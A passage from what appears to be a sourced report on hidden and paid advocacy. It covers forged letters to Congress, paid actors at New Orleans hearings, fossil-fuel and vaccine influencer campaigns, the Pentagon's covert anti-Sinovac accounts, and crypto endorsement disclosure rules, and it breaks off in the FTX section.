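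Bonner sent at least a dozen forged letters to three House members. Talking Points Memo reported that the letters carried the letterheads of a local NAACP group and of Hispanic, seniors', women's and veterans' organisations. Tom Perriello, a first-term Democrat from Virginia, received letters in the name of Creciendo Juntos, a Hispanic community group in his district. The seniors' letter, reprinted in Mother Jones' *Bonner’s Latest Astroturf Admission (Plus More Fake Letters)* (2009), asked for changes to protect older people from higher electricity bills.

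Bonner called itself a victim of fraud and blamed a temporary employee, whom it fired. The forgeries appear to have been one person's work, but Mother Jones concluded from the committee's documents that deception was part of how the firm normally operated. The temp certainly did not decide to delay reporting the letters. Bonner knew about the forgeries on 22 June, four days before the vote, but told none of the recipients until 13 July, according to DeSmog's *Bonner & Associates Coached Employees To Lie To Generate Letters to Congress* (2009). ACCCE found out two days before the vote and did not warn them either.

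ACCCE and Bonner gave the committee 58 letters from the campaign. ACCCE said 12 were false, and investigators had confirmed 13 false letters by late August. Mother Jones found that ACCCE's contractors had also misled real community groups about why they were asking for support. Those groups agreed to sign, but some might have refused if they had known that a coal lobby wanted the letters.

The forgeries did not change the result in the House. The bill passed 219 to 212, according to The Hill's *Coal group, grassroots firm knew of forged letters before climate vote*. DeSmog's *ACCCE Coal Lobby Drops Bonner & Associates Over Forged Letters* (2009) reports that two of the three recipients, Kathy Dahlkemper and Chris Carney of Pennsylvania, voted against it, and Perriello voted for it. If Perriello had also voted against it, the bill would still have passed 218 to 213. Nobody has shown that the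 letters decided the two Pennsylvania votes. Both members were known to be undecided, and their state mines coal. The Senate never passed the bill, but the forged letters had gone only to House members.

ACCCE dropped Bonner in August. In October the House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming held a hearing on what its chairman, Ed Markey, called a fraud on Congress. Markey had co-written the bill and was not a neutral judge of its opponents, but ACCCE and Bonner had both admitted that letters were forged.

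### Paid actors in New Orleans, 2017 and 2018

Eight years later, a different energy company, Entergy New Orleans, hired Hawthorn to round up supporters for public hearings on a proposed $210 million gas plant. Entergy, the city's monopoly electricity supplier, wanted to build the plant in the east of the city and needed approval from the city council, which regulates the company. Hawthorn hired Crowds on Demand, a California company that supplies crowds for a fee.

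The Lens' *Entergy investigators* recounts that dozens of people, some of them professional actors, received $60 to $200 each to attend meetings in October 2017 and February 2018. Their instructions, quoted in Earthjustice's *At Power Plant Approval Meeting, Paid Actors Spoke*, included "Tell nobody you’re being paid." One man, Keough, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that he wasn't political and had first thought the job was for a commercial. He went because he needed money for a hotel room.

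Unlike the supposed signers of the forged letters, Keough and the others were real people whom council members could see, but Crowds on Demand had invented their support for the plant. The crowds may also have done harm that letters can't, by taking up limited seats. Opponents sued over the council's procedures and said it had shut some of them out of a meeting. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that helped the opponents, says residents were locked out while actors spoke. Entergy's own inquiry found that many of the plant's supporters were sincere and that its staff had recruited them, according to iNFOnews. That may be true, but council members had no way to tell the sincere speakers from the paid ones.

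The council approved the plant 6 to 1 in March 2018. In May The Lens, a local news site, reported the payments. Entergy blamed Hawthorn and denied knowing about them. The council then hired a legal team led by a former federal prosecutor. Their 62-page report quoted text messages in which Entergy's chief executive in New Orleans, Charles Rice, asked how many people Hawthorn had arranged. The company's communications manager replied "50 people and ten speakers", WGNO reported. The price was $6,500.

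The investigators concluded that Entergy "knew or should have known" about the payments, which covers both deliberate deception and failure to ask obvious questions. Entergy objected strongly to the word "knew", saying that Hawthorn had assured it in writing that nobody was paid and that the investigators had left this out of their report, according to The Loyola Maroon's *Investigation sheds light on possible Entergy dishonesty*. The texts don't settle whether Rice knew where the $6,500 would go, since a firm can charge for finding volunteers, but an executive who pays for a crowd of a fixed size has good reason to ask how the contractor will find the people.

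The council fined Entergy $5 million, about 2.4% of the plant's cost. Bloomberg Law's *Entergy New Orleans Fined $5 Million in Paid Actors Scandal* (2018) reports that executives also had to take ethics training and that the company could not recover the fine from customers. Courthouse News reported that Entergy later sued Hawthorn over the cost of the investigation and described the $5 million as a "charitable contribution". The Alliance for Affordable Energy, which was leading a lawsuit against the approval, thought the penalty was far too small.

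The plant opened in 2020. The council had approved it 6–1, so it might well have passed without any hired supporters, and nobody has shown that the actors changed a member's mind. But the hearings were meant to show the council what residents thought, and Entergy's contractors had made them unreliable for that purpose.

### Cooks and gas stoves

By then, cities and states were beginning to restrict gas in new buildings to cut carbon emissions and indoor pollution, which threatened gas utilities' future sales. Stoves account for only a small share of gas use, but they are important to the utilities' argument because many people who don't care how their water is heated do care how they cook.

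In 2018 the American Gas Association, which represents investor-owned gas utilities, hired about six Instagram creators to promote gas stoves. Nearly all deleted their posts after Mother Jones reported on the campaign, according to the Energy and Policy Institute's *Southwest Gas launches a pro-fossil gas social media influencer campaign*. The institute is a watchdog group that investigates utilities and opposes much of what they lobby for. The American Public Gas Association, which represents municipal utilities, then started its own campaign, "Natural Gas Genius", through the public relations firm Porter Novelli. Vice reported that the campaign's Instagram advertisements promised new homebuyers savings and "unlimited coziness". Porter Novelli hired one creator, Kate Arends, before it dropped the association as a client because the work conflicted with the firm's climate commitments.

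Disclosure was poor in the campaign that Southwest Gas, a utility in Nevada and Arizona, appears to have launched in 2022. Laci Cerrone, who posts as lasvegasgal, cooked eggs on a gas stove in a TikTok video that did not name the sponsor. Her similar Instagram post named Carusele, the marketing company that promoted it, but not the utility. Lanny Chin, a Las Vegas chef, labeled his post #sponsored without naming the sponsor. Most of the posts linked to Southwest Gas's website, so a viewer who clicked could have worked out who the sponsor was. The institute, which is not a regulator, argued that the posts might break Federal Trade Commission guidelines.

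According to documents reported by Gizmodo, the Propane Education and Research Council, a federally recognised trade body, paid better-known people, including Matt Blashaw, a home-renovation presenter on HGTV, and Emily Calandrelli, a science communicator with a Netflix show.

A cook who takes this money may believe everything in the post. Even CleanTechnica's *Hey Chefs, Want To Make A Difference In The Climate Movement?* (2025), which urges chefs to give up gas, acknowledges that they like its precise control and even heat. A clear label with the utility's name would remove most of the deception in these posts. In New Orleans, labelling the hired speakers would have defeated the organisers' purpose, because a council has little reason to listen to people who admit they were paid to agree. Bonner's letters were forged, so disclosure could not have made them genuine.

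Even with accurate labels, the posts would have left out relevant evidence. Chin's, for example, covered savings for restaurants but omitted evidence that gas stoves pollute indoor air. The size of that risk is disputed. The American Gas Association cites a 2013 report that found no link between gas cooking and childhood asthma, while other research has found one. But the industry's interest in stoves did not depend on how large the risk was. The Counter's *Utility companies are using social media to bolster support for gas stoves* quotes an email in which an executive argued against waiting for scientific data before promoting them.

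The association has also recruited ordinary people. In 2023, when the Consumer Product Safety Commission asked for information on the hazards of gas stoves, the association spent between $6,000 and $7,500 on Facebook advertisements promoting a template letter to people aged 65 and over. More than 2,700 of the comments the commission received were probably copies of that letter, according to Energy and Policy Institute's *American Gas Association Facebook campaign targets agency exploring health risks*. That works out at less than $3 a comment. The senders were real people who chose to comment, like many of the smokers who wrote to OSHA in 1994. Advocacy groups of all kinds use template letters, but a regulator learns little from additional copies of the same letter.

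It is hard to find a law that these creators changed. In 2020, two years before the Southwest Gas campaign, Arizona barred its cities from restricting gas service. The utility had supported the bill and given thousands of dollars to the legislators who sponsored it, according to an Energy and Policy Institute newsletter. The creators may have helped keep gas popular, which could affect later decisions, but none of the accounts of these campaigns measures that.

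### Oil companies and their creators

The best available count of oil companies' work with creators is from 2023. DeSmog's *Revealed* (2023) identified more than 100 influencers around the world who had taken money to promote fossil fuel companies since 2017, with nearly 60 million followers between them. The true number must be much higher, because DeSmog's *‘Be a PleniDude’* (2026) reports that TotalEnergies alone once got more than 400 creators to dance to the same song on Instagram within an hour. The 2026 article also gives the figure of 100 for Britain alone, apparently by mistake. Clean Creatives' *F-list 2026* (2026) lists 1,321 fossil fuel contracts, but it counts advertising and public relations agencies, not creators. Neither organisation is neutral. DeSmog investigates fossil fuel companies and asks its readers to help hold polluters accountable, and Clean Creatives campaigns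 for agencies to stop working with them.

Most of the known posts promoted a brand or product rather than a position on a law. BP used at least 17 creators to advertise its rewards app, including Alex Galbally, a British "dad influencer", who posed at a petrol station with four of his children. He deleted the post after DeSmog contacted him. In India, where the law did not require ad labels until 2023, few of the posts for one Shell campaign carried them. One labeled post, by the actress Radhika Apte, still got 3.6 million views. The news agency AFP separately found creators promoting oil companies in four countries. eNCA's *Oil firms pay Insta, TikTok influencers for ads* reports that one of them, an American with 2.7 million TikTok followers, had labeled her visit to a Shell station as a paid partnership.

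Some companies want to change what people think of them. In 2017 Shell sponsored a journey to the South Pole by the explorer Robert Swan and his son Barney, who used its biofuels. Edelman, Shell's public relations firm, says in advertising its own work that the campaign reached 600 million people and made Shell's audience 31% more likely to believe that the company was committed to cleaner fuels. Arild Wæraas, who studies corporate greenwashing at Oslo Metropolitan University, doubts that such campaigns measurably improve oil companies' reputations. Barney Swan said that the energy transition requires working with big industry, and Shell says that customers need to know about its low-carbon products.

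In the most elaborate recent case, the sponsor was openly identified. Plenitude, an energy retailer and renewable power producer controlled by the Italian oil company Eni, held a "Be a PleniDude" camp in Milan in September 2025. More than 500 people applied, and fifteen attended five days of training in how to explain energy to young audiences. Six received year-long contracts. By mid-May 2026, the six had made 36 posts for Plenitude's own TikTok account, each with millions of views. Many were about saving energy at home. DeSmog judged the posts in an earlier Plenitude series to be accurate and properly labeled, and no campaign described so far has a better record on disclosure.

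DeSmog objects to the overall message that individual choices can deliver the transition without regulation. Plenitude also presents itself mainly as a green company, although renewables bring in less than a quarter of its revenue, and its parent company, Eni, sees no reason for Plenitude to mention the connection. Switching to LED bulbs is still good advice. Determining whether that advice makes viewers less willing to support limits on oil and gas would require evidence other than view counts.

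### Funded supporters in 2026

Energy companies still pay for apparent citizen support. Canada Action, which campaigns for oil and gas, calls itself a grassroots movement. Noakes (2026), in *‘Grassroots’ Pro-Industry Group Receives Millions in Sponsorship Money, Financial Records Show*, reports that it took in more than $2.9 million in sponsorships in 2024, while donations came to $15,604, about 0.5% of its revenue. Past sponsors include the oil producer Cenovus, but Noakes does not identify who paid in 2024. Canada Action did not respond to him. A Calgary real estate agent founded the group in 2012. Its followers may be sincere. Shane Gunster, a communications professor, told Noakes that this was a "subsidized public," in which companies find people who already agree with them and pay to amplify their views.

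American gas companies have hired politicians to reach Democrats. Natural Allies, a group the companies back, paid $240,000 in 2024 to the advisory firm of Michael Nutter, a former mayor of Philadelphia, according to Spotlight PA (2026). Nutter can reach people who trust him but might not listen to a gas company. His seat on the group's leadership council is public, so an audience can at least find the connection.

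### Climate groups and their messengers

Climate groups use many of the same methods, but there is much less evidence that they pay creators in secret. The Gas Leaks Project, an American nonprofit, ran a national campaign called "Hot and Toxic", which parodied reality television to warn about pollutants in natural gas. Campaign Canada's *Why Gas Leaks Project made a 'toxic' reality TV campaign* reports that the campaign included influencers, but not what they earned or how they labeled their posts.

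A coalition of climate organisations founded the group in 2022, and climate advocacy groups and individuals fund it through the nonprofit Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, according to DeSmog's *Landmark Study Reveals Gas Stove Emissions Boost Childhood Asthma Rates, Adult Deaths* (2024). Like ICE, it chooses words for their effect. Its director said that 72% of Americans view natural gas favourably, but that the figure drops sharply when they hear that it is methane and toxic. It is right that natural gas is mostly methane, whereas ICE's claim that Minneapolis was getting colder was false. But if the group paid creators, it owes viewers the same information that Southwest Gas owed them.

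Other groups recruit chefs. CleanTechnica describes a programme that trains them to use induction stoves and talk about the switch, hoping they will become "climate ambassadors". There is no sign that it also pays them. The Global Cooksafe Coalition, which well-known chefs and property developers launched in 2022, also promotes electric cooking. edie's *Property developers and chefs launch global ‘cooksafe’ drive* names the developer Lendlease as a member, but does not say whether any of the chefs received money.

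The clearest record of hidden payments involves Tom Steyer, a billionaire who has long funded climate campaigns. His campaign for governor of California paid Josh Greene and other creators. Some of the posts supporting Steyer mentioned environmental concerns, and a news report on a California State Senate website found that they did not disclose the payments. The posts show that a major climate funder's campaign could be as careless about disclosure as a gas utility, but they are only indirect evidence about climate groups because they promoted a candidate, not a climate policy.

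The gap in the evidence may exist partly because DeSmog, the Energy and Policy Institute and Clean Creatives all investigate fossil fuel interests. Conservative outlets have examined liberal money, as The Daily Signal did with Chorus, but that programme was not about climate. Fossil fuel companies also have far more money to spend on marketing than most climate groups. The evidence does not establish that both sides have done the same things, or that climate groups have never hidden a payment.

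## Vaccines: covert offers to creators and openly paid health messages

In the tobacco and climate campaigns, most of the known money came from companies defending a product. With vaccines, sponsors paid creators on both sides. By mid-2021, large trials and millions of doses had shown that the main Covid-19 vaccines sharply reduced severe illness and that serious side effects were rare. That spring, a marketing agency run largely from Russia offered creators money to call the Pfizer vaccine deadly. In the same months, American states and cities paid other creators to recommend vaccination.

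### The Fazze offers

In May 2021 Mirko Drotschmann, a German journalist with more than 1.5 million YouTube subscribers, received an email from Fazze, an influencer marketing agency. Léo Grasset, who runs a French science channel, got a similar one. Haynes and Carmichael (2021), in *The YouTubers who blew the whistle on an anti-vax plot*, report that Fazze offered Grasset €2,000 to take part and said its client wished to remain anonymous. Grasset tweeted that the client had a "colossal budget", as quoted in The Local's *French social media influencers offered money by foreign company* (2021).

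Both men pretended to be interested, and Fazze sent them detailed instructions. They were to tell viewers that, according to leaked data, the death rate after Pfizer's vaccine was almost three times the rate after AstraZeneca's. Fazze wrote, "Act like you have the passion and interest in this topic," and told them not to mention a sponsor and to present the warning as their own spontaneous advice. Hiding a sponsor is illegal in France and Germany.

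The brief mixed true and false material. One of its links led to a genuine Le Monde article about a leak from the European Medicines Agency. The article contained nothing about vaccine deaths, but sharing it would have made the death figures look as if they came from the leak. Those figures counted people who had died some time after a dose, whatever the cause. In the countries concerned, more people had received Pfizer's vaccine than the others, so more deaths would have followed it even if it had harmed nobody.

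Drotschmann went public on 18 May and Grasset followed within a week, according to *Don’t blame Russian trolls for America’s anti-vaxx problem. Our misinformation is homegrown* (Zhang, 2021). The articles Fazze had asked them to share then disappeared from the web, except for Le Monde's. Fazze also closed its website. *Influencers say Russia-linked PR agency asked them to disparage Covid jab*, in The Irish Times, noted that Fazze had claimed a London address where it was not registered. At least four other French and German creators said they had also turned Fazze down.

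Two other creators had probably accepted the offer. The German journalist Daniel Laufer identified them as Ashkar Techy, an Indian YouTuber who usually jokes about cars and dating, and Everson Zoio, a Brazilian prankster with more than three million Instagram followers. Each had posted an uncharacteristic video that repeated Fazze's claims and shared its links, and both had worked on earlier Fazze promotions. They removed the videos after Laufer contacted them but did not answer his questions.

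Facebook, now Meta, then investigated its own platforms. Its *July 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) linked 65 Facebook accounts and 243 Instagram accounts to Fazze, a subsidiary of a UK-registered firm that operated mainly from Russia. The investigators also found a previously unreported round from November and December 2020, when the accounts spread memes suggesting that AstraZeneca's vaccine would turn people into chimpanzees. Even this claim started from a fact, since the vaccine uses a modified chimpanzee virus. A handful of health and wellness creators shared the same hashtags and petitions, and Facebook thought Fazze had probably recruited them.

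The fake accounts failed. In one week of December, about 10,000 Instagram posts carried the campaign's hashtags, but the operation's posts drew only around 1,000 likes in total. Some posts paired Portuguese hashtags with Hindi memes. Two petitions together gained fewer than 1,500 signatures. The paid creators' posts did slightly better, though Facebook could see only some of that part of the campaign because it also ran on YouTube and TikTok.

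Nobody has publicly established who hired Fazze. Both rounds coincided with government decisions on the targeted vaccines, and some politicians suspected Russia, which was promoting its own vaccine, Sputnik V. The Russian embassy in London denied any interest in undermining vaccination. A British director of Fazze's parent company, AdNow, told Haynes and Carmichael that he had not known about the contract and could not name the client. The agency's Russian base makes a Russian client plausible, but the client could have been from elsewhere.

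Ben Nimmo, who led Facebook's investigation, said that Fazze had assumed creators "wouldn’t do any of their own homework, but two did", according to Arab News' *Facebook shuts down anti-vaccine influencer campaign*. This doesn't show that creators generally refuse such offers. Many creators in NewsGuard's sting were open to a secret fee, though it was for supporting a candidate, which many people would find easier to accept than inventing a health scare. Fazze also happened to approach a journalist and a science presenter, who were well placed to spot bad data. It is unknown how many creators Fazze approached, and those who accepted had good reason to keep quiet.

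### The US military's campaign against Sinovac

The most serious covert vaccine campaign on record used fake accounts rather than paid creators. A Reuters investigation, reprinted by TimesLIVE as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), found that the US military secretly tried to discredit Chinese medical aid from spring 2020 until mid-2021. In the Philippines, it used accounts posing as locals to tell Filipinos that masks, test kits and the future vaccine from China were fake. Reuters identified at least 300 of these accounts on X, most of them created in the summer of 2020. China's Sinovac vaccine reached the country in March 2021 and was the main one available there for about a year.

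The military adapted the message for Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East by claiming that China's vaccine contained pork gelatin. One image it made showed a pig built out of syringes. Sinovac says its vaccine contains no pig products, and many Islamic authorities would have permitted a life-saving vaccine even if it contained them.

Rivalry with China, not public health, motivated the campaign. Chinese officials had suggested, without evidence, that the virus came from the US Army, and American commanders feared that Chinese aid would win over the region. "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud," one senior officer told Reuters. Some doubt about an untested vaccine was reasonable in the summer of 2020, but the anti-vaccine posts continued into April 2021, when Filipinos were being offered the vaccine and had few alternatives.

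At least six senior State Department officials objected to the military's anti-vaccine messages, but a secret 2019 order had allowed commanders to bypass them. In the summer of 2020, Facebook warned the Pentagon that Facebook staff had easily identified the fake accounts. The military promised to stop its Covid propaganda but did not. In spring 2021, the Biden White House ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages.

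Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died as a result. By June 2021 only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, but that figure doesn't measure the posts' effect. Together, the accounts had only tens of thousands of followers. Filipinos also had other reasons to hesitate, including a scare over a dengue vaccine a few years earlier and a long-standing distrust of China.

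The Pentagon has admitted part of this. In a June 2024 document, it told the Philippine government that it had questioned Sinovac's safety and efficacy and had made "some missteps", according to The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024). But a spokesman said an initial review had found that the military was not responsible for the posts Reuters published, and he would not say whether contractors had run the accounts. A Pentagon audit had found that the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, had not hidden the accounts' origin well enough, according to a person who knew of the review. The company still won a $493 million contract in February 2024 to continue providing clandestine influence services.

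Current and former military officials told Reuters that the military also uses influencers and front groups overseas. Reuters did not report any paid creators in the Sinovac campaign.

### Creators paid by states and cities

The American campaigns for vaccination were much more open. Colorado hired the Denver firm Idea Marketing, which signed up 126 creators, including doctors, musicians, restaurateurs and mothers. They were paid $400 to $1,000 a month for eight vaccine posts, according to Denver7's *Colorado influencers paid to share vaccine message to diverse communities*. That is $50 to $125 a post. The state supplied approved information, asked creators to put it in their own words and had the final say before publication.

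*To fight vaccine lies, authorities recruit an influencer army* (2021) reports that the posts carried the label "paid partnership with Colorado Dept of Public Health and Environment". Some creators also told followers about the arrangement themselves. Ingold's *Colorado is betting big on vaccine influencers* describes a hairstylist in Breckenridge who told her roughly 5,000 followers in a video that she was about to work with the state, adding, "By no means is it me pushing it on you."

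Followers could see who had paid for a post, but Colorado was less open about the programme as a whole. For *Colorado is paying social media influencers to tout COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), Axios had to file a series of records requests, starting in May 2021, to learn the cost and the creators' names. The documents showed an $8.8 million contract, funded with federal relief money. The firm's initial plan set aside $286,500 for creators, about 3% of the total.

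San Jose, California, paid 49 local creators between $200 and $2,500 each in May and June 2021, according to Coda Story. Their posts named the city as the paying partner. MediaPost's *Cities use social media program* reports that the Knight Foundation, a charity, provided $125,000 and that city officials checked the facts in every post before publication. One of the creators, Mike Morea, usually posts make-up tips in Spanish. He had hesitated about the vaccine himself and shared the experience with his followers when he got his dose.

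XOMAD, the agency behind the San Jose campaign, also ran one for Guilford County, North Carolina. Route Fifty's *'Vaxfluencers' Getting Residents to Get the Shot* (2021) reports that the campaign cost $100,000 over two months and produced 58 posts on Instagram, Facebook and Twitter. That is about $1,700 a post, though the count may leave out short-lived Instagram stories. Creators received between $50 and $1,000. Cassie Bustamante, a home-decor creator who took part, lost some followers, but far fewer than she had feared.

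The White House enlisted more than 50 creators to promote COVID-19 vaccination, including Ellie Zeiler, a 17-year-old with over 10 million TikTok followers. Many were unpaid, according to Good Morning America, but they gained status, and an interview with Anthony Fauci, the president's chief medical adviser, brought them a lot of engagement. Advertising lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit wrote in *White House taps influencers to promote COVID-19 vaccinations* that they could not tell whether the White House had asked these creators to disclose the relationship.

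There is little good evidence that any of these campaigns raised vaccination. XOMAD's chief executive, Rob Perry, said that rates climbed one to three days after creators posted. But creators often posted about weekend clinics, so the clinics themselves could explain a rise a day or two later. XOMAD's *COVID-19 Vaccine Outreach* (2021), a case study of San Jose, reports that the share of residents with at least one dose rose from 73% to 85% during the campaign and the weeks after it. XOMAD was evaluating its own work and had no comparison city. US regulators also authorized Pfizer's vaccine for younger adolescents four days after the campaign began.

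Guilford County's figures are somewhat better evidence, because its vaccination rate sometimes rose while the state's fell, but they cover only one county over two months. In *Can social media influencers change vaccine skeptics' minds?* (Los Angeles Times, 2021), an Oklahoma City health official acknowledged that the effect on vaccinations was hard to measure. Jeff Niederdeppe, a health communication researcher at Cornell University, expected employers' vaccine requirements to achieve more.

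### The flu-shot evaluation

A campaign from before the pandemic was evaluated more carefully. From October 2018 to March 2019, the nonprofit Public Good Projects paid 117 creators to promote flu vaccination among African Americans and Hispanics, two groups with low vaccination rates. Each creator had between 500 and 10,000 followers on at least one account. *Using social media influencers to increase knowledge and positive attitudes* (Bonnevie, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how the creators chose from approved messages and wrote their own posts around at least one approved fact. The posts said "flu shot" because "vaccination" had negative associations. Payments averaged $84.46 per creator, with a maximum of $360.

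The researchers compared eight regions that received the campaign with eight states that did not. They surveyed 4,904 African American and Hispanic adults online before the flu season and a different 5,447 after it. The share who thought the flu shot's side effects were worse than flu fell from 33.8% to 31.8% in the campaign regions and rose from 35.4% to 36.5% in the comparison states. The share who said their friends thought the vaccine was ineffective fell from 33.2% to 30.1% in the campaign regions and hardly changed in the comparison states.

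After the flu season, 44.4% of respondents in the campaign regions and 42.0% in the comparison states said they had been vaccinated. The difference was not statistically significant. It was also smaller than a gap from before the campaign, when 55.6% of respondents in the campaign regions and 51.0% in the comparison states said they got a flu shot every year or most years.

The changes in attitude are weak evidence too. Bonnevie and colleagues tested whether answers had changed within each area, but they did not report a test of whether the two areas had changed by different amounts. A rough calculation from their percentages suggests that even the largest difference between the two areas' changes, about three points, could be due to chance.

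Of people who remembered seeing a flu-shot post from someone they follow, 50.9% reported getting vaccinated, compared with 43.3% of those who didn't. But people who already favour vaccines may be more likely to follow such creators or remember such posts. The researchers, most of whom worked for the organisation that had run the campaign, acknowledge this and the problems of using different people in each survey. Their study shows that small creators will do this work for little money and that some audiences respond warmly, but not that the posts led to more vaccinations.

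The approach spread anyway. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) expanded its own trial with small creators, according to AdExchanger's *The CDC uses digital advertising to reframe the narrative around flu vaccines*. The plan for a later South African study, *Assessing Community and Social Media Influence to Increase Influenza Vaccine Uptake*, treats it as already proven that small creators can motivate under-vaccinated groups.

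### Creators who sell the alternative

Creators can make much anti-vaccine content without a sponsor because they can earn money directly from their audience. MediaPost's *I'm not a doctor, but I play one on social media* cites a University of Washington study of posts that tell women they are bad mothers if they vaccinate their children. The posts often link to an unproven "natural" remedy. Some links belong to affiliate programmes, which pay the creator a commission on each sale. Others lead to multilevel marketing schemes, in which sellers also earn from the sales of people they recruit.

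These creators write their own scripts, and there is no agency or brief for a journalist to expose. Disclosing their commission on the remedy would be accurate, but might not make viewers think about the rest of the post. Frightened parents are more likely to buy, so the creators have a financial interest in the warning as well as the product, though many may sincerely believe in both.

In 2021 the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *The Disinformation Dozen* attributed almost two-thirds of the anti-vaccine content it studied to twelve people. The centre campaigns for platforms to remove accounts like theirs. Its sample covered content that users had posted or shared 812,000 times over about two months. The finding is about reach and does not show how much the twelve earned.

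People also spread vaccine misinformation without pay, because they believe it. Renée DiResta, then a misinformation researcher at Stanford, pointed out that people who think a vaccine will hurt you talk about it every day, while a recruited creator posts and moves on. Zhang, a former Facebook data scientist, argued that foreign operations such as Fazze distract from misinformation that originates in America. Fazze reached very few people, which supports her argument.

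### Vaccine messages in 2025 and 2026

The federal government, which had recruited creators in 2021, said little about measles vaccination during the 2025 outbreak. The CDC posted about measles ten times on three platforms from January to the start of August, compared with an average of nearly 46 times in the same months of the previous four years. None of the ten posts supported vaccination, according to CIDRAP's *CDC social media silence during 2025 measles outbreak left void*. In 2026 the CDC confirmed almost 2,500 cases, the most since the 1990s, according to WDET's *Health experts use social media to push back against misinformation*. That year Jay Bhattacharya, a senior federal health official, did urge measles vaccination in a video.

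Other governments still work with creators. Gavi's *Beauty queens for HPV* describes how Liberia's health ministry recruited online personalities, including beauty queens, to counter rumours about the HPV vaccine, which prevents cervical cancer. Schiffrin notes that authorities in France and Canada also use creators for health information. Some health experts now offer creators training and support to help them make better videos of their own (Glauser, 2026, *Influencing the Influencers*).

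### Hidden payment for a true message

The flu campaign's organisers made its posts "unbranded" so that they would match the rest of a creator's page. Bonnevie and colleagues call this native advertising and argue that people spend more time with such posts than with obvious advertisements. An unbranded post can still carry a paid label, and they do not say whether these posts did. But the argument for making posts blend in can also justify leaving the label off.

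The public-health case for doing so is serious. Flu contributed to as many as 61,000 American deaths in the 2018–19 season. A person who distrusts the government may ignore a health department's post but listen to a parent who gives the same accurate advice. A CDC official told AdExchanger that opponents of vaccines often take over the discussion under the agency's posts, while small creators get a much friendlier response. If the creator also believes the advice, the viewer seems to lose little by not knowing about an $84 fee.

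But accurate statements can still mislead, as Fazze's use of the Le Monde article shows. Zhang separates misinformation, which depends on what someone says, from inauthenticity, which does not. Concealing a sponsor can be a problem even if every word is true, because viewers take the creator's enthusiasm as independent evidence. Viewers rely heavily on this kind of trust when judging whether a vaccine is safe, since few can check the trials themselves.

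Exposure of secret payments could also do more damage in health than in most fields. According to research cited by Bonnevie and colleagues, African Americans and Hispanics are more likely than other groups to think that flu vaccination is just a way for doctors to make money. If a newspaper revealed that a health organisation had secretly paid people to persuade these groups, the report would seem to confirm the suspicion that the campaign was meant to overcome.

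In a much more extreme case, the CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination programme in Pakistan as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. The programme's discovery set off a backlash against an unrelated polio campaign, including attacks on health workers, according to TimesLIVE. After the Sinovac story, the Center for Global Development's *It’s Time to Ban Intelligence Operations from Interfering in Public Health* called for an end to such operations. Leaving the label off an honest flu post is a far smaller deception, and none of these cases shows how much it would reduce trust.

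No one has shown that vaccine campaigns need to hide payments to creators. Colorado labeled its posts and still exceeded its targets for views and engagement. The state did not run the same posts without labels, so we can't tell whether the labels reduced either one. Even so, the result means that those who want to hide the payment should have to show that secrecy is necessary.

Viewers also have reason to want the sponsor's name even when the sponsor is a government. In April 2021, while Colorado's creators were starting to promote vaccination with federal money, an account run by the US military was telling Muslims in Central Asia that a Chinese vaccine contained pork.

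## Crypto: paid endorsements and an industry-built voter movement

Colorado's creators told their followers who was paying them. If a company had paid them to promote its securities, such as shares, American securities law would also have required them to say how much they were paid.

Cryptocurrencies are digital tokens that people trade online, often hoping the price will rise. Crypto companies paid celebrities and creators to recommend tokens and trading platforms. Later, the largest American exchange organised crypto owners to press Congress for the rules the industry wanted. Securities law applied to some of the endorsements but not to the political campaign.

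### Section 17(b) and the Kardashian post

Congress aimed Section 17(b) of the Securities Act of 1933 at tip sheets and newspaper articles that looked like unbiased opinion but that someone selling stock had paid for. Its text, available on the legal database Casemine, covers anyone who publishes or circulates a communication that "describes" a security in return for payment from an issuer, underwriter or dealer, even if the communication doesn't offer the security for sale. That person must fully disclose the payment and its amount. The rule also covers payment received "indirectly", so a sponsor can't avoid it simply by sending the fee through an agency.

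On 13 June 2021 Kim Kardashian, a reality television star, promoted a token called EMAX to her roughly 225 million Instagram followers. EthereumMax, the company behind the token, had paid her $250,000. Her post linked to the company's website, which had instructions for buying the tokens. LexBlog's *Kim Kardashian ordered to pay over $1.26 million for securities violation* (2022) notes that the post also carried the hashtag "#AD".

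The hashtag showed that Kim Kardashian's post was an advertisement, but not how much she had earned. An official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, said that a promoter must disclose the "nature, source, and amount" of the payment. The FTC requires paid posts to be clearly labeled but does not require promoters to disclose the fee, as the law firm Davis+Gilbert explains in *SEC Penalizes Kim Kardashian Over $1 Million for Paid Crypto Post* (2022).

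Kardashian settled in October 2022 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. According to the SEC (2022), she agreed to give up her fee with interest, about $260,000, and to pay a $1 million penalty, four times the fee. She also agreed not to promote crypto securities for three years. LexBlog describes section 17(b) as a strict-liability rule, meaning the SEC doesn't have to prove that a promoter intended to deceive anyone.

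The amount paid helps followers judge how much an endorser had to gain. A fee of $250,000 would probably make more people wary than the average $84 creators received for promoting flu shots.

But the rule covers only securities. It applied to Kardashian because the SEC treated EMAX as a security, broadly because buyers were investing in the hope of profiting from other people's work. If a token isn't a security, section 17(b) doesn't require a promoter to disclose the fee. Much of the industry's dispute with the SEC was about which tokens are securities. Section 17(b) also wouldn't normally cover a creator paid to tell followers to call a senator about a crypto bill, since that post needn't describe a security.

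### Creators paid by FTX

The crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, is serving 25 years in prison for stealing roughly $8 billion from customers. Before the collapse, FTX had spent heavily on endorsements. The American football player Tom Brady reportedly received $30 million in stock that is now worthless, and the model Gisele Bündchen $18 million, according to Baker McKenzie's *Tom Brady, Larry David, Gisele Bundchen and other celebrities* (2025). FTX also paid YouTubers who give advice on money and investing.

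Customers began suing the promoters within days of the bankruptcy. Most courts don't let private investors sue under section 17(b), so the customers relied largely on state securities and consumer-protection laws. They also accused the promoters of joining a conspiracy to defraud them.

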